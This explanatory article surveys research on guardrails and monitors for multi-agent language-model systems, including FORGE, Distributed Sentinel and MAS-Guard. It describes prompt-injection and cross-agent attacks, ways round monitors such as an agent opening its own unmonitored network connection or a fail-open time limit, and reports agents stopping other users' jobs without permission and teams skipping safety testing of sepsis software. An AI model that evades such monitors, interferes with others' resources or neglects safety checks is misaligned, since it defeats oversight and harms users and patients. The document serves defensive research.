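A company has two language-model agents that email the same client, each with a guardrail that enforces the company's ban on sending out employees' health data. The planning agent writes that the designs will be late because one of the project's two designers is on medical leave. The booking agent writes that Ana can't attend meetings before March, so Ben, the other designer, will come instead. Both guardrails allow the emails because the first names nobody and the second gives no reason for Ana's absence. But from the two emails together, the client can work out that Ana is the designer on medical leave.

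Robots can fail in a similar way, for example when two filters both use up the same safety margin.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) calls cases like the two emails context-fragmented violations. Each action complies with the policy given the acting agent's information, but together the actions break it. Wu and Gong prove that a guardrail with only one agent's information can't reliably detect such a violation. The booking agent's guardrail has the same information whether or not the planning agent has sent its email, so it must make the same decision in both cases. It can either allow the message about Ana and miss the violation, or block the message even when it would be harmless. A better judge would not help, because its input still wouldn't show whether the planning agent had sent its email.

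Some rules are simple to enforce across several agents. If two assistants together may pay a plumber no more than 100 euros a day, they can share one counter of the amount paid. Private information is harder to control because agents rewrite it as they pass it on.

### Tracing information across agents

Wu and Gong's main example is a secret project called Titan. The research department's agent records that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, mentions the fix in a customer email. Only the research department's records show that the project is confidential. If another agent first shortens the entry to "Improved login security", a search for "Titan" finds nothing, although the information still comes from the secret project.

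A guardrail can deal with this by recording where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, which stores every message, tool call and tool result in a graph and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When a model writes a message, FORGE links it to everything in the model's conversation history. Some of these links will be wrong, which can cause FORGE to block allowed actions but not to miss violations.

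The designer writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. A typical rule is

$$\text{secret}(e)\ \Leftarrow\ \text{dependsOn}(e,e')\ \wedge\ \text{secret}(e').$$

An event counts as secret if it depends on another secret event. FORGE applies this rule repeatedly, so the secret label follows the information through any number of agents and summaries. Another rule can then block any email to an outsider if the email depends on both secret data and an untrusted document.

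FORGE guarantees that no action the policy forbids is carried out, provided that it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and that its record of events and links is accurate. An agent that opens its own network connection outside the monitored software escapes the check.

Neither of the emails about Ana influenced the other, so a rule that follows only the links leading to the second email would miss the first. The policy would also need a shared record of what the client has already received, and someone would have to specify which facts are harmful in combination.

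Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of five agents that assess whether a drug is linked to a health problem. The agents need a supervisor's approval before they query a database of drug labels. In 15 trials without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none and still got all 15 answers right, although the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. When FORGE blocked a query during a task, the agents asked for approval and tried again.

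FORGE reduced performance more on AgentDojo, the benchmark in which a single agent reads material containing an attacker's instructions. Successful attacks fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Under a stricter policy, which blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, it completed 33.2 per cent. The attacker's instructions came from one of the benchmark's standard attacks, so no attacker revised them in response to FORGE.

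Palumbo and colleagues also demonstrate a privacy rule between agents. A manager's agent asks when Alex is free, and Alex's personal agent drafts an answer that mentions a doctor's appointment and dinner with his parents. A language model checks the draft and rejects it because it reveals why Alex is busy. The personal agent then tries again with access only to the rejected draft and the objection, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. The second answer gives only the times. The rule depends on the language model that checks the drafts, and they acknowledge that if it missed a violation, the result would be a privacy breach.

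### Guardrails that query each other

FORGE keeps one graph for the whole system, but departments may not want to share their records. Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, instead gives each agent its own guardrail, and all the agent's messages and tool calls pass through it. When the research agent sends its note about Titan, its guardrail attaches a signed token that points to the project's record. Before the marketing agent emails customers, its guardrail queries the research guardrail to check whether information from that record may go to outsiders. The research guardrail returns only yes or no, so the marketing department never learns why the email is forbidden.

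The prototype also has a list of dangerous combinations of data, such as salaries with personal details. It blocks an external message if both kinds have appeared anywhere along the chain that led to it.

Wu and Gong tested the system on 200 invented cases, 160 of which were violations. It caught 96 per cent of the violations, compared with 74 per cent for a language model that judged one action at a time and 48 per cent for a keyword filter. Of the 20 cases where someone could infer restricted information from indirect clues, the system caught 19 and the other two methods caught none.

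However, the published rates imply that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 harmless cases, while the other two methods blocked none. The harmless cases were designed to resemble violations, so the system would probably block a smaller share of ordinary messages. Twenty-four engineers and compliance officers reviewed a sample of its decisions and expected it to block fewer than 2 per cent of legitimate operations, but that seems optimistic.

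Wu and Gong also had eight language models act as agents that knew only their own department's policies. The filter reduced the share of possible violations that the models committed from between 14 and 98 per cent, depending on the model, to between 3 and 6 per cent. But Wu and Gong applied the filter to the models' decisions in fixed cases, so the results don't show what an agent would try after being blocked. The researchers also assume that no attacker controls any of the agents.

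### Local checks with a shared control layer

A company may also use other companies' agents, whose internal steps it can't inspect. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines guardrails inside the agents that allow it with a control layer that checks messages between all the agents. Inside an agent, three judges look for malicious instructions from the user, malicious instructions in tool results, and consequential actions that the user didn't ask for.

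The control layer has a charter for each agent that describes the agent's role and what it may send and receive. Ordinary code checks whether two agents may communicate and whether a message has a permitted format, while a language model checks the content. Depending on the violation, the system gives the agent feedback, asks the user to confirm, or blocks the message. If the checks call for different responses, the system applies the strictest one.

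In one test, an agent was supposed to prepare a quiz for one student, but the request expanded to include access to every student's records. The agent's local guardrail and the checks on routes and formats allowed this, but the control layer blocked it because the charter didn't permit such access.

Kachuee and colleagues used six benchmarks, four of them with several agents. Across all six, the share of successful attacks fell from between 27 and 31 per cent to between 4 and 9 per cent, depending on the model behind the agents. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by no more than 1.6 percentage points. They also switched parts of the system off to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against agents based on GPT-5.6-Terra:

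| Checks in use | Instructions spreading between agents | Leaks of private data | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 27.1 |
| Routes and formats only | 22.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Local guardrails only | 23.8 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Message content only | 12.0 | 5.7 | 21.7 |
| Everything | 11.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

More than half the attacks in the last column targeted single agents, which makes local guardrails look very effective there. Local guardrails hardly helped against instructions that spread from one agent to another, but checking message content halved the success rate of those attacks. The full system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 14 to 5 per cent on the four benchmarks with several agents.

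The exact checks on routes and formats achieved little by themselves, probably because a harmful message can take a permitted route in a permitted format. Most of the protection therefore comes from language-model judges, which can make mistakes. With agents based on Grok-4.3, 26.6 per cent of the attacks that spread between agents still succeeded. The control layer also has an optional time limit, and it lets a message through if the checks exceed that limit, whereas a robot's filter would normally brake.

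The attacks came from the benchmarks and did not adapt to the guardrail. Kachuee and colleagues don't publish their judges' exact instructions because an attacker could use the guardrail's feedback to develop stronger attacks.

### Agents in teams check less

A guardrail can block a harmful action, but it can't make an agent look for problems or fix them. Two studies from late 2026 show that this limitation matters when agents work in groups, though neither study tested safety filters.

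*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all based on the same model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

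Teams gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents. For the two least capable models, the differences were about 1 and 5 points. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing an agent alone therefore doesn't reveal how a team of the same agents will behave.

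Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

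The researchers also tried having a reviewer approve each programmer's work before it counted as finished. This resembles a filter on each part of the project, and it did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers got the best results by making one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Making one agent responsible is similar to assigning a safety constraint to one robot, and it has the same weakness.

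All the models in the study were versions of Claude, so teams based on other companies' models may behave differently.

### Separate users, shared resources

The agents in those teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person but shared a budget, a calendar or a deadline. It compared these groups with a single agent that served everyone.

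In one test, agents ran computing jobs on a shared budget that was too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. Many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of 16. Unlike robots in deadlock, which this resembles, nothing prevented these agents from acting.

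Other agents were too forceful. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those based on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results, although the affected users would probably have objected. If both kinds of agent shared a budget, those that don't interfere would probably lose out, like a robot that always gives way.

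In another test, agents did better when they shared an order of priority. Four agents each tried to get a software change accepted before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all four changes. Separate agents achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible result, and a single agent achieved just over 90. The groups reached 97 per cent when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader started by announcing which change to drop. Agents based on Opus 5 did about as well without the leader, as long as they knew the order.

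Paliskara and colleagues found that different measures worked in different settings. The measure most like a safety filter made an agent read the others' messages before it committed to something on everyone's behalf.

### What carries over from robots

Language-model agents differ from robots in several ways that affect what a filter can guarantee:

| | Robots | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
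| State | Mainly positions and speeds, which sensors can measure | Messages, files, permissions and what each agent has read; what people can infer from them is hard to measure |
| Limits on others' actions | Physical limits, such as top speed and braking | Permissions limit which tools an agent can use, but hardly limit what it can write |
| Safe fallback | Often braking, though not for a drone in flight | Often doing nothing, though a task or payment may then fail |
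| Shared protocol | Fixed shares or rights of way, if every robot has the same software | Message formats, charters and priorities, some of which agents may misread or ignore |
| Speed of adaptation | Usually over repeated encounters | Often within one task, right after a refusal |

The basic design carries over well to language-model agents. All three guardrail systems check actions outside the model that proposes them, so their protection doesn't depend on that model proposing safe actions. Ramnauth and colleagues apply the same structure, borrowed from robotics, to conversations. In their system, one model proposes a reply and another checks it against rules that designers can change without retraining the first model. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the system can only estimate the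 state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules.

FORGE is the closest that guardrails come to a robust filter. It can enforce a rule even against agents that learn or cooperate to get around it, provided that the rule depends only on recorded events, such as a supervisor's approval, and that all the agents' actions pass through the monitor. Like the limits on a cyclist's speed, these two conditions are assumptions behind the guarantee. But designers can help make them hold, for example by taking away an agent's access to email, whereas they can't control how fast a cyclist rides.

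Designers should also test language-model agents with the guardrail in place, as they should with robots. The results on shared deadlines suggest that agreed priority rules also work for language-model agents, but an agent can ignore a written priority unless software enforces it.

Safety proofs that rely on known dynamics and bounded actions do not, in general, carry over to language-model agents. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that these agents' environments don't provide the model that a shield needs. For example, a shield cannot use an equation to predict what a client will conclude from two emails, or rely on a physical limit to rule out a third email that makes matters worse.

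### Guarantees in layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose replacing such proofs with a chain of probabilistic guarantees. They use the same assume-guarantee reasoning as the shields for a line of cars, but apply it to layers of checks around one agent.

In one example, a language model controls a care robot that has to visit three residents and check that they have enough to drink. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the user's wishes and the care home's policies. The second checks whether the robot is approved to act in its current surroundings, and cancels one visit because a medical procedure is taking place in the room. The third controls the robot's movements, for example with a control barrier function (CBF). Each layer's guarantee serves as an assumption for the next layer.

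Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers because the information needed for safety checks becomes available at different times. Nobody can check whether a room is free before observing it, or whether a robot's arm is pressing too hard before it moves. They conclude that no single layer can ensure safety. This is partly a matter of definition, because they would count one program that made all three checks at the right times as three layers. But their argument shows why a guardrail that checks only the plan is not enough.

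If the three guarantees hold with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then

$$P(\text{all three hold})\ \ge\ p_1+p_2+p_3-2.$$

With 99 per cent for each layer, the result is at least 97 per cent, even if failures in different layers are related. For instance, layers that use the same language model may all fail on the same task. The formula still holds in that case, but its result may be too low, so a system that is safe enough may fail to qualify.

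Finding the probabilities is harder. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply directly. Designers have to repeat the measurements when they replace the model or the surroundings change. The guarantee also covers only safety, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer that blocked everything would satisfy it.

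Their proposal applies only to a single agent. If ten agents each kept their guarantee in 99 per cent of tasks, the same reasoning would ensure only that all ten did so in at least 90 per cent. That 99 per cent might also fall after it is measured, because other agents can mislead the ten or learn which requests get through. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction between agents back to a person with the authority to give it. FORGE's graph could help trace those instructions, but it wouldn't supply the probabilities.
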